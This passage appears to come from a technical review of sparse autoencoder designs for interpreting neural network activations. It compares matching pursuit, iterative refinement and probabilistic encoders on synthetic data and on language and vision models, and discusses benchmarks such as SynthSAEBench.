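These results favour the MP-SAE but are weak evidence about the limits of a one-step encoder. The dictionary has 20 linearly independent atoms in 20 dimensions, so it is invertible and one linear step could have computed every code exactly. The one-step SAEs failed because they learned a different dictionary. The L1 penalty encourages this in the ReLU SAE, because a parent and child with weights of 1.5 each together add 3 to the L1 norm, while a single merged atom can reconstruct their sum with a weight of 2.12.

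The MP-SAE had no such incentive. The other SAEs had to meet an average L0 of 1.36, while the MP-SAE kept adding atoms until the residual was shorter than 0.05 or the set of active atoms stopped changing. But the L1 penalty cannot be the whole explanation, because BatchTopK has none and still showed absorption. The data also contained at most one active atom per level, which is the case matching pursuit handles exactly.

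### Digits, photographs and captions

On MNIST, with 1,000 atoms, the MP-SAE reconstructed digits better than ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs at every sparsity level tested. With 10 active atoms, its reconstruction kept improving as the dictionary grew, while the others levelled off. The atoms with the largest average weights looked like whole digits, and the most frequently used ones looked like pen strokes. The encoder usually picked the digit-like atoms first and then added strokes.

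Costa and colleagues take this order as a hint of hierarchy. The order comes partly from the algorithm, which picks the atom with the largest inner product first and leaves a shorter residual for later atoms to fit. The whole-digit atoms are stronger evidence of hierarchy, because the algorithm doesn't require the atoms with large weights to look like recognisable digits.

For photographs, Costa and colleagues used final-layer activations from the vision models CLIP, DINOv2, SigLIP and ViT. Each SAE had 25 times as many atoms as the activations had dimensions, and trained for 50 epochs on the roughly 1.3 million images of ImageNet. The MP-SAE explained more of the variance at the same L0 on all four models. They suggest that it may be finding some of the features that a linear encoder cannot find. Better reconstruction is only indirect evidence of this, and when Engels and colleagues ran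 gradient pursuit on frozen SAE dictionaries, the nonlinear error barely fell.

They also used the Babel function to measure overlap. It gives the largest total overlap between any atom and r others. The MP-SAE's dictionary as a whole had more overlap than those of the one-step SAEs, but the atoms its encoder used together had less. This fits the design, since similar atoms do little harm if the encoder rarely picks them for the same input.

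The vision-language test used four models that map images and captions into one shared space, with about 100,000 images and 500,000 captions from the COCO dataset. Each SAE used five active latents per input. For each latent, Costa and colleagues computed a modality score:

average weight on images / (average weight on images + average weight on captions)

Most latents in the one-step SAEs scored near 0 or 1, meaning they responded almost only to captions or almost only to images. Many of the MP-SAE's latents scored near 0.5. The researchers suggest that early steps remove what is specific to images or text and leave the shared content for later steps. The score does not measure whether a latent has the same meaning in images and captions, so a latent that responded to zebras in images and kitchens in captions could also score 0.5.

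### Changing the number of steps after training

Each step can only reduce the error, so a user can run a trained MP-SAE for more or fewer steps without retraining. On DINOv2, its error kept falling as the number of steps increased. A TopK SAE's error often rose when k was raised far above its training value, and a ReLU SAE's error levelled off because it had no more active latents to add.

Costa and colleagues saw the same pattern on a language model with about a million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. They trained the MP-SAE with 100 active latents, and its error kept falling beyond 100. Early in training, however, extra steps hardly helped, so the algorithm guarantees only that they don't increase the error. The same flexibility is available without training with matching pursuit, by running a greedy solver on an ordinary SAE's dictionary for any number of steps.

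### Chanin's test on Gemma 2 2B

The experiment on children's stories measured reconstruction and overlap, but not whether the latents were useful. David Chanin's *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs* (2025) tested their usefulness on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. He trained seven SAEs with about 32,000 latents each on 300 million tokens. Two were MP-SAEs that stopped when the residual was short enough, with average L0s of about 85 and 265. A third, "static" MP-SAE always took 85 steps. The other four were a BatchTopK SAE and a Matryoshka SAE at each of those two L0s.

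All the MP-SAEs reconstructed the activations better than the one-step SAEs with the same L0. But they did noticeably worse at sparse probing on more than 140 datasets, whether the probes used the single best latent or the best 16. They also had much more absorption on the standard benchmark, although reducing absorption was one of the main reasons for the design. The Matryoshka SAEs had the worst reconstruction and the least absorption.

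Training an MP-SAE took about 24 hours on an H100 graphics card with a limit on the number of steps, and more than 100 hours without one. A one-step SAE took about two hours. The static version trained more than three times as fast as the other MP-SAEs and reconstructed slightly better, so Chanin recommends it for training MP-SAEs. Each step requires a full encoder pass, so at this size 85 steps take about 6.4 billion multiplications per token, more than Gemma 2 2B needs.

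Chanin also noticed that in the MP-SAEs with lower L0 the atoms became shorter than 1 because the software does not fix their length. An atom of length 0.9 removes only 81 per cent of the residual along its direction, so the encoder may pick the same atom or a similar one again. He leaves open whether this is a harmful shortcut or a useful way to limit interference.

### How greedy selection can absorb a general feature

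Suppose a general feature has the direction (1, 0) and a specific one has the direction (0, 1), and the specific feature never occurs without the general one. With these true atoms, matching pursuit needs two steps to reconstruct (1, 1), an input with both features at strength 1. If a merged atom, (0.71, 0.71), replaces the specific one, matching pursuit needs only one step.

| Input | Inner product with general atom | Inner product with merged atom | Code (general, merged) |
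|---|---|---|---|
| General feature only, (1, 0) | 1 | 0.71 | (1, 0) |
| Both features, (1, 1) | 1 | 1.41 | (0, 1.41) |

The merged dictionary reconstructs each of the two inputs in one step. The general latent is off whenever the specific feature is present at full strength, so using it to detect the general feature will miss those inputs. If the number of steps is limited, the encoder can use the saved step for another feature, which improves the reconstruction, so training for reconstruction favors the merger. The MP-SAE could take as many steps as it needed on the synthetic tree, so saving one brought no benefit. This may be why absorption appeared on Gemma but not on the synthetic tree.

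A one-step SAE can also gain from merging, but its encoder has to learn when to turn the general latent off. In this example, the row (1, −1) turns it off. With hundreds of specific features, one row would have to cancel each of them without changing the latent on other inputs. Matching pursuit turns the latent off automatically, because subtracting any merged atom also removes the general feature. Chanin likewise suspects that the more expressive encoder causes the extra absorption, though he did not test this separately.

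### Why the two sides disagree

Chanin concludes that MP-SAEs are promising for research on SAE design but should not be the first choice for interpreting language models. He thinks they probably improve reconstruction through degenerate solutions rather than by learning the model's features better. He calls his analysis "not rigorous", and it covers one layer of one model. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), he and Garriga-Alonso later found the same combination of good reconstruction and poor feature recovery on synthetic data.

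Costa and colleagues present the MP-SAE as a tool for hierarchical features, not as a better SAE in general, and warn that it may suit flat or entangled features poorly. Their main evidence comes from images, and a later comparison suggests that the kind of data matters. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) trained MP-SAEs and five other kinds of SAE on two vision models and two language models, with 12,288 atoms and an L0 of about 128. The table gives their sparse probing scores, which use different measures for vision and language and are comparable only within a row.

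| Model | Latents used | MP-SAE | Best of the other five SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (vision) | 1 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| | 5 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| DINOv2 (vision) | 1 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| | 5 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Pythia-160M (language) | 1 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| | 5 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 Small (language) | 1 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| | 5 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

The MP-SAE ranked at or near the top on the vision models and last on both language models. Both groups' results may therefore be right for the models they tested. Choi and colleagues do not explain the difference. Text may contain more features that occur only with a more general one, which would make absorption more beneficial, but their experiment did not measure that.

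They also found many duplicate atoms in MP-SAEs, a problem that *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* had warned of. Once the encoder picks one of two nearly identical atoms, subtracting it removes almost all the evidence for the other, so there is no penalty for keeping both. Training can then use the small difference between them to fit noise. Anyone reading the latents sees one feature split between two of them.

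The problems with these encoders may come more from choosing atoms greedily than from iterating. Vafaii and colleagues, who include both Chanin and Fel, describe the results of iterative inference on language models as mixed. Their encoder, which revises all the latents together at each step, beat BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU SAEs at sparse probing on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. They also changed how the dictionary is trained, so the gain may not come from the encoder alone.

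## Adding learned refinement steps to a sparse autoencoder

An encoder that revises all its latents at every step, as LISTA does, can correct an early mistake, unlike the matching pursuit SAE. In 2026, several researchers published SAEs with such encoders. The extra steps improved the codes considerably on synthetic data, but on real activations the gains were smaller and some measures got worse.

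### A free inhibition matrix

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) try to make SAEs more consistent. Two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting points often learn different atoms and codes, so a feature found in one may be missing from the other. In their definition, an SAE is nearly identifiable if independent training runs with unlimited data would give almost the same dictionary and codes, apart from the order and signs of the latents.

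Their multi-step encoder is close to the original LISTA:

z(t) = AbsTopK( S z(t−1) + W(x − b) ), with z(0) = 0

The first of the five steps is an AbsTopK encoder, which allows negative weights, and the other four are corrections. Nelson and colleagues report that the results changed little between three and ten steps. Each step adds W(x − b) again, so a latent dropped at one step can return at the next.

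The encoder matrix W starts as an approximate inverse of the decoder, and the encoder and decoder share the offset b. Every entry of S is a free parameter, not tied to the dictionary. With the 4,096 latents used in these experiments, S has 16.8 million entries, compared with 6.3 million in the encoder and decoder matrices together. Training still took only about 10 to 15 per cent longer than for a TopK SAE, probably because much of the time went to running the language model to produce the activations.

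A better encoder cannot make the codes consistent if the dictionary allows several equally good codes. For example, suppose four different atoms lie in one plane and k is 2. Any two non-parallel atoms can reconstruct every point in the plane, so two encoders with the same dictionary could reconstruct inputs equally well but activate different latents. Nelson and colleagues prove a general version of this result, so a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes.

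To prevent it, they add a penalty on overlap between atoms that are likely to compete. For each input, they select the atoms of the 2k latents with the largest pre-activations, sum each atom's squared inner products with the others in that set, and average the sums. With k = 40 and 768-dimensional activations, atoms in random directions would have a penalty of about 0.10. On the language model Pythia-160M, training with the penalty lowered its value for an AbsTopK SAE from 0.183 to 0.114.

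They also prove that two SAEs must have nearly the same dictionary and codes if both have low reconstruction error, little overlap of this kind, and sufficiently varied supports and weights. The difference goes to zero as the reconstruction error does.

### Stable on synthetic data, less stable on real activations

Nelson and colleagues tested the encoder on synthetic data with 4,096 true atoms in random directions, and on activations from Pythia-160M and the vision model DINOv2. They trained several SAEs of each kind, matched the atoms between each pair, and compared which latents were active. The agreement score is the number of latents active in both codes divided by the number active in at least one. The inputs have length 1, so an error of 0.148 is about 15 per cent of an input's squared length.

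| Encoder | Synthetic: error | Agreement | Pythia-160M: error | Agreement | DINOv2: error | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.113 | 0.166 | 0.398 | 0.217 | 0.519 |
| AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.487 | 0.177 | 0.631 | 0.235 | 0.524 |
| AbsTopK with overlap penalty | 0.318 | 0.487 | 0.179 | 0.526 | 0.237 | 0.585 |
| The same with five steps | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.148 | 0.375 | 0.191 | 0.356 |

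On synthetic data, the five-step encoder almost removed the reconstruction error and gave nearly identical codes in every run. When the true atoms were clustered, which makes them harder to tell apart, its agreement was still 0.873, compared with 0.497 for the one-step version. TopK did badly partly because it cannot represent negative weights, and half of the true weights were negative.

On both real models, the five-step encoder had the lowest reconstruction error and the lowest agreement. An agreement of 0.375 means only about 22 of the 40 active latents matched. The dictionaries also became less similar. On Pythia-160M, the average cosine similarity between matched atoms fell from 0.858 with one step to 0.797 with five. However, the sizes of the weights agreed better than a TopK SAE's, with a normalised difference between matched codes of 0.297, compared with 0.492.

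Nelson and colleagues conclude that the main remaining obstacle is optimisation, not the encoder's expressiveness. The synthetic results and the low errors on real activations show that the five-step encoder can compute good codes, but separate training runs reach different solutions.

This is plausible, but they did not test it directly. Their theorem guarantees close agreement only when the reconstruction error is small, and an error of 15 per cent may allow many different dictionaries to fit equally well. Even a perfect optimiser could then find a different one on each run. They also mention that the SAEs may be too small for the data. Comparing the runs' final losses would help to separate these explanations. If runs with the same loss still learn different dictionaries, the objective does not determine a single answer, but if the losses differ, some runs have probably stopped at worse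 solutions.

The synthetic data were also easier because they lacked weak features, which are harder to tell apart from interference. Each code kept the 40 largest of 4,096 draws from a standard normal distribution, so almost all the active weights had magnitudes between about 2.6 and 4. Real activations may contain many weak features.

On Pythia-160M, the five-step encoder's better reconstruction improved the language model's predictions but not the results on sparse probing or spurious correlation removal. The model's loss was 3.906 when the reconstruction replaced the activation, compared with 3.974 for TopK. Sparse probing scores were nearly the same, at 0.908 and 0.909. On spurious correlation removal, the five-step encoder scored 0.293, the lowest of the four, and TopK scored 0.381. Nelson and colleagues suggest that this test favours TopK because its weights cannot be negative, and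 setting a latent to zero clearly means that its concept is absent only under that constraint. However, Zhu and colleagues had found that AbsTopK, which allows negative weights, did better than TopK on the same test.

### When one step can read out the features

How much a correction can improve a code depends on how good the first step is. In *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, Vompa (2026) calculates when an encoder whose rows equal the atoms can read out every feature accurately. Features that a fixed linear map can recover this way are called linearly accessible.

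The pre-activation of latent i is its true weight plus interference, the sum of zⱼ(dᵢᵀdⱼ) over the other active latents. Suppose the atoms point in independent random directions in m dimensions. Each inner product then has mean zero and variance 1/m. If there are k active latents with weights of at most 1, the standard deviation of the interference is at most √(k/m). The probability that the interference on one latent exceeds ε is at most

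2 exp( −mε² / 2k )

Adding this up over all n latents gives a condition for the whole code. With probability at least 1 − δ, no pre-activation is off by more than ε if

m ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2n/δ)

Vompa's full theorem also allows for noise by reserving part of ε for it. The guarantee applies to any one support chosen independently of the dictionary, and the required dimension grows in proportion to k. A guarantee for every support at once needs a dimension that grows roughly as k². Interference grows with k in the worst case, when all the overlaps push a pre-activation in the same direction, but only with √k when the overlaps are random and partly cancel. Vompa cites a proof by Garg, Kleinberg and Peng that no linear decoder can do much better in the worst case.

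For example, suppose there are 16,384 random atoms in 2,304 dimensions, the width of Gemma 2 2B's activations, and every active weight is 1. A threshold of 0.5 separates active from inactive latents if every pre-activation is off by less than 0.5. By the formula, a 99 per cent chance of this requires at most 19 active latents. With 85 active latents, the standard deviation of the interference is about 0.19. By a normal approximation, about 75 inactive latents will then cross the threshold, so a one-step encoder would return nearly as many false latents as true ones.

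Vompa compared the normal approximation with simulations of 40,000 trials per setting and found that it was close when failures were rare. Vompa calls the application to language models speculative. Learned atoms are not independent random directions, real weights vary in size, and training can change the encoder's rows to reduce interference.

### Refining a TopK code

Vompa's IHT-SAE, named after iterative hard thresholding, adds residual feedback to a TopK SAE:

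z(0) = TopK( W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc )

z(t) = TopK( z(t−1) + η(t) Dᵀ(x − b_dec − Dz(t−1)) )

The first estimate uses its own trained encoder matrix, as in an ordinary SAE, while every correction uses the transposed dictionary Dᵀ. Each correction adds only one trained parameter, its step size η(t). With no corrections, the IHT-SAE is identical to a TopK SAE.

The earlier animal example shows how this can remove a false latent. The atoms are (1, 0, 0) for "animal", (0, 1, 0) for "dog" and (0, 0.8, 0.6) for "cat", and the input is (0.7, 1, 0), an animal that is a dog. If k is 2 and the encoder's rows equal the atoms, the first code gives dog a weight of 1 and cat a weight of 0.8. Dog and cat both account for the same part of the input, so the residual has a negative inner product with each of them.

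| | Animal | Dog | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK start | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| After one correction, step size 1 | 0.7 | 0.36 | 0 |
| After two corrections | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |

The first correction removes cat and activates animal, and the second restores dog to its full weight. The code is then exact.

However, keeping only the top k latents can prevent later steps from correcting a mistake. In the earlier example with the atoms (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6, 0.53) and the input (1, 1, 0), TopK with k = 2 starts with the incorrect third atom and only one of the two correct ones. With a step size of 0.5, the corrections settle at (0.44, 0, 0.94) or (0, 0.44, 0.94), because the missing atom never gains enough weight in one step to displace either active latent. ISTA avoids this because it doesn't limit the number of active latents.

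Vompa trained the IHT-SAE on synthetic data with 1,024 features in 128 dimensions, with and without noise, and reports that with refinement it recovered the true supports better than a one-step TopK SAE. The tests on real activations used a layer of the vision model CLIP, run on photographs of pets, and a layer of the language model Qwen3-4B, run on simple children's stories. Each SAE had 32 active latents and four times as many atoms as dimensions. The added loss is the increase in the original model's cross-entropy loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation.

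| Encoder | CLIP: variance explained | CLIP: added loss | Qwen3-4B: added loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.700 | 0.056 | 0.100 |
| IHT-SAE, 4 corrections | 0.751 | 0.029 | 0.098 |
| IHT-SAE, 8 corrections | 0.758 | 0.023 | 0.125 |
| IHT-SAE, 16 corrections | 0.758 | 0.026 | 0.132 |
| Matching pursuit, 32 steps | 0.762 | 0.020 | 0.041 |

On CLIP, sixteen corrections increased the variance explained, and four gave almost 90 per cent of that increase. On Qwen3-4B, four corrections made almost no difference, and with eight or sixteen the model's predictions were worse than with a plain TopK SAE. The matching pursuit SAE did best on both models and used about as much computation as sixteen corrections.

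Vompa argues that the right solver depends on how the weights are distributed. In Qwen3-4B, a few weights are far larger than the rest. Matching pursuit subtracts these first, so they don't distort the choice of smaller ones. In CLIP, the weights are more similar in size, and the difference between the methods is smaller.

This explains matching pursuit's advantage but not why extra corrections did harm. The training loss may be the reason. On Qwen3-4B, every encoder explained about 99.9 per cent of the variance, so the large weights probably dominated the squared error. The step sizes may then have suited those weights at the expense of smaller ones that the language model needs for its predictions. Vompa trained on only about 10 million activations, and longer training might change the result.

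### Inhibition derived from a probabilistic model

Vafaii and colleagues remove the encoder matrix altogether. Their model, BeFOND, treats each feature as either present or absent. Each latent rᵢ is the probability that a feature is present, whereas in other SAEs a latent measures the feature's strength. In BeFOND, the length of a feature's atom sets how strongly the feature appears when present.

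BeFOND minimises a quantity called the variational free energy. It is the expected reconstruction error, weighted by the noise level, plus β times a penalty for moving away from reference probabilities. For simplicity, let the noise have the same variance s² in every dimension, although BeFOND learns a separate variance for each. If zᵢ is 1 with probability rᵢ and 0 otherwise, and the latents are independent, the expected squared error is

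‖x − Dr‖² + Σᵢ ‖dᵢ‖² rᵢ(1 − rᵢ)

The second term is the error due to uncertainty about which features are present. Differentiating with respect to rᵢ gives the evidence for latent i:

aᵢ = [ dᵢᵀx − ½‖dᵢ‖² − Σⱼ≠ᵢ (dᵢᵀdⱼ)rⱼ ] / s²

The last term, the inhibition between latents, has the same form as ISTA's explaining away, with probabilities in place of weights. D and s² determine this term completely.

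BeFOND updates the log-odds uᵢ = ln(rᵢ/(1 − rᵢ)). Ordinary gradient descent on uᵢ would multiply the evidence by rᵢ(1 − rᵢ), which is tiny when a latent is almost certainly off, so the latent would barely respond to new evidence. The natural gradient measures the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities, and this cancels the factor. With the settings of the main synthetic runs, each step is

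uᵢ(t+1) = uᵢ(t) + aᵢ(t)/β

The first step starts from learned prior probabilities, which are the same for every input. After each step, the current probabilities become the penalty's new reference, so the penalty limits how far each step can move but does not pull the code back to the prior.

In the earlier example with atoms (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1), suppose the input is atom 1, s² is 0.1, β is 1 and every latent starts with a probability of 0.1. After one step, atom 1's probability is 0.88, and atom 2's has risen to 0.35 because atom 2 overlaps with the input. On the second step, atom 1's high probability lowers atom 2's to 0.01.

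### What happens without the inhibition

Vafaii and colleagues tested the inhibition on synthetic data with 16,384 features and 4,096 latents. They varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536, since fewer dimensions force the atoms to overlap more. BeFOND learned the most accurate atoms at every level of overlap and had no dead latents, which are latents that never activate.

Removing the interactions between latents made the learned atoms less accurate, and the loss of accuracy grew with the overlap between atoms. Restoring only the interactions that suppress other latents recovered much of the accuracy. Restoring only those that excite other latents, which occur between atoms with negative inner products, activated nearly the whole dictionary without a comparable improvement. This is good evidence that explaining away during training helps an SAE learn better atoms, because the experiment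 directly manipulates the interactions, whereas comparisons with ordinary SAEs change several things at once.

BeFOND also uses the natural gradient to learn its dictionary. Under ordinary gradient descent, a feature that appears in one in a thousand inputs has a small average gradient, so its atom improves slowly. Vafaii and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, the natural gradient corrects the atoms of rare and common features at the same rate. BeFOND computes these updates directly from the final probabilities, without backpropagating through the inference steps.

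BeFOND was trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with 50 million tokens and evaluated with ten inference steps. The table shows results for dictionaries with 524,288 latents. Probing is the accuracy of a classifier that uses one latent. RAVEL tests whether changing latents can alter one attribute of an entity, such as a city's country, without altering its other attributes.

| Model | Training tokens | Probing, one latent | RAVEL |
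|---|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | 50 million | 0.789 | 0.827 |
| Best one-step SAE with the same training budget | 50 million | 0.774 | 0.748 |
| Gemma Scope, published JumpReLU SAE | 8 billion | 0.774 | 0.756 |
| Mean-field model, iterative inference | 50 million | 0.751 | 0.685 |

BeFOND matched Gemma Scope's probing accuracy after only about 6 million tokens. The comparison isn't quite even, because Vafaii and colleagues whitened the activations for their own models, which rescales them and removes correlations between dimensions, while Gemma Scope kept its original preprocessing. Probing accuracy differed less with five latents instead of one, and on other probing measures the models' ranking changed with dictionary size.

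The mean-field model in the last row also infers each code iteratively but trains its decoder with Adam, the usual optimiser. It did worse than the one-step SAEs on both tests, so iterative inference alone was not enough to beat them, and BeFOND's way of learning the dictionary probably contributed to its success. BeFOND's current version takes 12 to 14 times as long to train as a BatchTopK SAE.

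### Several encoders instead of more steps

In *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders*, Sun, Wang and Hu (2026) trace several common SAE faults to using one encoder for all inputs. These faults include dead latents, feature absorption, feature splitting, in which several narrower latents divide up one feature, and dense latents, which are active on a large share of inputs. They found that sparser codes usually made several of these problems worse.

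They tested their explanation by relying less on the shared encoder. Semi-amortised inference keeps the encoder and refines its code with a solver, while non-amortised inference uses only the solver. They report that these changes significantly reduced various faults.

The detailed results are more mixed, according to a summary by Vafaii and colleagues. Extra ISTA steps improved the reconstruction of BatchTopK SAEs but hardly changed their probing scores. Using ISTA without the encoder made splitting worse for a TopK SAE on Gemma and left more dead latents in standard SAEs on Pythia. On Pythia-160M, both semi-amortised and non-amortised inference made interventions more selective and generally raised scores for steering the model's text.

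More dead latents under ISTA do not necessarily mean worse inference. If a solver can reconstruct every input at a lower loss without an atom, that atom's latent never activates. The encoder may have been activating it by mistake, or the atom may be a poor version of a real feature.

Sun and colleagues' own design, LocA-SAE (local amortised SAE), is a compromise between one shared encoder and a separate optimisation for each input. It uses angular variance to group latents that are close in meaning, and divides the amortised encoding among the groups. A group can then specialise in separating easily confused latents, where a shared encoder is likely to perform worst. LocA-SAE has no refinement steps.

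LocA-SAE eliminated dead latents on Gemma, but Vafaii and colleagues note that it scored below a standard SAE on the same probes. Activating every latent evidently did not make the latents better at detecting concepts. Vafaii and colleagues are promoting a rival method, so an independent comparison of the two methods would be valuable.

### In what order to try them

The designs differ in their training data, dictionary sizes and sparsity, so their published scores can't be used to rank them directly. However, the computation they need and the ways they fail suggest a sensible order in which to try them.

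Frozen-dictionary inference with an existing SAE is worth trying before changing the encoder. If the solver reconstructs much better than the encoder, a few learned refinement steps may capture part of the gain. If it does not, refining that SAE's codes will achieve little, although better inference during training could still produce better atoms.

The easiest encoder to try next is a TopK SAE with one to four residual corrections through Dᵀ, as in the IHT-SAE. The corrections add only a few trained numbers and, because they use Dᵀ, stay matched to the dictionary as it changes during training. If the step sizes start at zero, the encoder begins as an ordinary TopK SAE, so the corrections can be added to a trained SAE to test whether they help. Comparisons on language models should include both a plain TopK SAE and a matching pursuit SAE, since each beat some versions of the IHT-SAE on Qwen3-4B.

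If separate runs disagree, the overlap penalty is the next thing to add. Nelson and colleagues report that it takes very little computation. It also suits residual corrections, because a step size near 1 is safe when the active atoms are nearly orthogonal. But the penalty raised the agreement between codes on DINOv2 and lowered it on Pythia-160M, so it may not fix the disagreement.

A free inhibition matrix S is small enough to train only when the dictionary is small. Of the designs, it also has the clearest evidence of instability on real activations. Anyone who uses one could initialize S to the weight-coupled value, I − WD, so that the first corrections already perform explaining away.

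BeFOND is the most promising choice when rare features matter and the extra training time is acceptable. It requires replacing the whole training procedure, so it is a poor way to test whether a few more refinement steps would improve an existing SAE. LocA-SAE is worth considering mainly when dead latents are the problem.

### Signs of trouble in training

The reconstruction error after each step is the first thing to check. It should usually fall from one step to the next, on unusual text as well as ordinary text. If it rises or swings back and forth, a step size is probably too large, or a free S is amplifying some latents. An average can hide this when it happens on only a few inputs, so the inputs with the largest errors are worth checking too.

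The language model's predictions can also get worse while reconstruction error falls. On Qwen3-4B, extra corrections made the predictions worse even though the variance explained stayed at about 99.9 per cent. The language model's added loss should be measured for each number of steps, and if it rises, the encoder should use fewer steps.

If the set of active latents hardly changes between steps, the corrections are only adjusting weights, and a refit of the active weights might work as well with less compute. If nearly every latent becomes active in an encoder without a fixed k, excitation between latents may be overwhelming inhibition, as it did in BeFOND's ablation.

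Training at least two SAEs from different random seeds reveals failures that a single run cannot. When their codes disagree, running the same solver on both dictionaries helps locate the cause. In Nelson and colleagues' synthetic test, one-step AbsTopK codes agreed at only 0.487, but a solver on the same dictionaries reached 0.914, so the encoder was the problem. For the five-step encoder on Pythia-160M, the solver's codes agreed no better (0.343) than the encoder's (0.375). More refinement steps are unlikely to fix this kind of disagreement, because the dictionaries differ or allow several equally good codes.

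## Judging whether a better encoder gives better features

Most of the stronger encoders reconstruct activations better than a one-step encoder, but an encoder can do this with the wrong atoms. In an extreme case, a dictionary has 4,096 atoms in random directions, unrelated to the input. The best-fitting atom then typically accounts for about 1.7 per cent of the input's squared length in 768 dimensions, and about 5 per cent in 256. Matching pursuit picks the best-fitting atom at every step, so it can keep lowering the error with atoms that have nothing to do with the data, and it gains more when the atoms are more crowded. A one-step encoder gains less because it picks all its atoms at once.

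### What each measure can miss

If the true features are known, one can check the atoms and the codes separately. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compute the MCC of the atoms from the cosine similarities between the atoms and the true directions, so this score does not measure the encoder. For the codes, they treat each latent as a detector of the true feature closest to its atom and compute the F1 of its activations. The F1 does not measure errors in the size of the activations.

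In sparse probing on a real model, the classifier sets its own threshold, so a latent that is often weakly active by mistake may score no worse for it. Large dictionaries also have an advantage, because some of their latents will correlate with a concept by chance.

Chanin and colleagues test for feature splitting and absorption using a word's first letter as the concept. They use a sparse probe to find the latents that best detect a given letter. The feature counts as split if allowing one more latent raises the probe's F1 by more than 0.03, a threshold that *Tree SAE* (2026) also uses. Absorption occurs when these latents miss a word that starts with the letter and a more specific latent carries the information instead. The test removes latents to confirm that they affect the model's output, which limits it to about the first 17 of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers. Absorption increases with the number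 of latents and with sparsity, so a comparison has to hold both fixed. A low absorption rate for first letters may not carry over to other concepts.

Stability across training runs can be measured without labels. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) counts the atoms whose closest counterpart in a second SAE has a cosine similarity above 0.7. A stricter count also requires the encoder rows to match. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that two training runs of an SAE with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared only 30 per cent of their features.

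Low stability is not always a serious fault. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the stable features carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones have little effect individually, and they can come from a subspace that every run recovers but divides into atoms differently. High stability can also mislead, because every run may wrongly merge the same two features into one atom.

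The last measure is the language model's loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation. Two codes with the same reconstruction give the same loss, even if they use different latents.

### SynthSAEBench

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built *SynthSAEBench* to make tests with known features more realistic. Its standard dataset has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active per input. Three properties make the features hard to recover:

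- Superposition: the directions are random and then pushed apart, but on average each feature still has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour.
- Hierarchy: 10,880 of the features form 128 trees. A child can be active only if its parent is, and at most one child of each parent is active at a time.
- Correlation: some features tend to occur together even without a parent in common.

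Some features are also far more common than others, with probabilities from 0.4 down to 0.0005. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, because an SAE on a real model probably has fewer latents than the model has features.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE architectures on synthetic data at L0s from 15 to 45, with five seeds each. Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 despite poor reconstruction. Matching pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but poor MCC and F1. BatchTopK and JumpReLU were nearly equal and fell in between. The ranking of Matryoshka and matching pursuit agrees with Chanin's earlier results on Gemma 2 2B, which is some evidence that the synthetic data resemble real activations in the relevant ways.

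They then varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. With fewer dimensions, the overlaps grew and every one-step SAE explained less of the variance. The matching pursuit SAE explained more, but its MCC and F1 fell, as one would expect if it were fitting the overlaps, as in the example with random atoms. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that more expressive encoders in general can overfit in this way, and that this may be why one-step encoders are so hard to beat. Their suggestion goes further than the experiment, which tested only greedy selection. The iterative encoder of Vafaii and colleagues, by contrast, learned more accurate atoms than one-step SAEs on similar data.

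The benchmark also suggests how well a one-step encoder could do. The best SAE had an F1 of about 0.88, while logistic regression probes trained on the true labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. Each probe has one row of weights and a threshold, as a JumpReLU encoder does for each latent, so a one-step encoder could detect these features much better than the trained SAEs do. Most of the shortfall therefore probably comes from what the SAEs learn rather than from using only one step. However, detecting a feature is easier than computing its weight in the sparse code, so extra steps could still improve those weights.

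Features in this dataset are single directions by construction, and nobody knows how correlated or hierarchical the features in a real model are. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore treat the benchmark as a minimum requirement, because an architecture that fails under these favourable conditions is unlikely to succeed on a language model.

### Which measures rank SAEs correctly

Researchers can also use known features to test the measures. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 SAEs on the *SynthSAEBench* data, using five architectures at seven L0s each. He added three degraded SAEs, two with random weights and one with shuffled atoms, and an oracle with the true directions and exact activations of the first 4,096 features. A good measure should rank the trained SAEs in roughly the same order as MCC or F1 does, and put the oracle at the top.

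Sparse probing did reasonably well, with a rank correlation with MCC between 0.48 and 0.87 for tasks that involved features the SAEs could be expected to learn. However, it is poor at distinguishing between good SAEs. With 16 latents, almost every trained SAE detected single features with over 99 per cent accuracy, although their MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR), which deletes latents to correct a biased classifier, was a poor measure of SAE quality. With ten latents deleted, SCR scores correlated with MCC at 0.65, but 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored above the oracle. With 500 deleted, the correlation was −0.64, so SAEs with higher MCC tended to score lower.

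Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) deletes the latents that matter most to a classifier for one class, such as a profession, and measures how much more accuracy that classifier loses than classifiers for related classes do. When ten latents were deleted, the correlation between TPP scores and MCC was close to zero.

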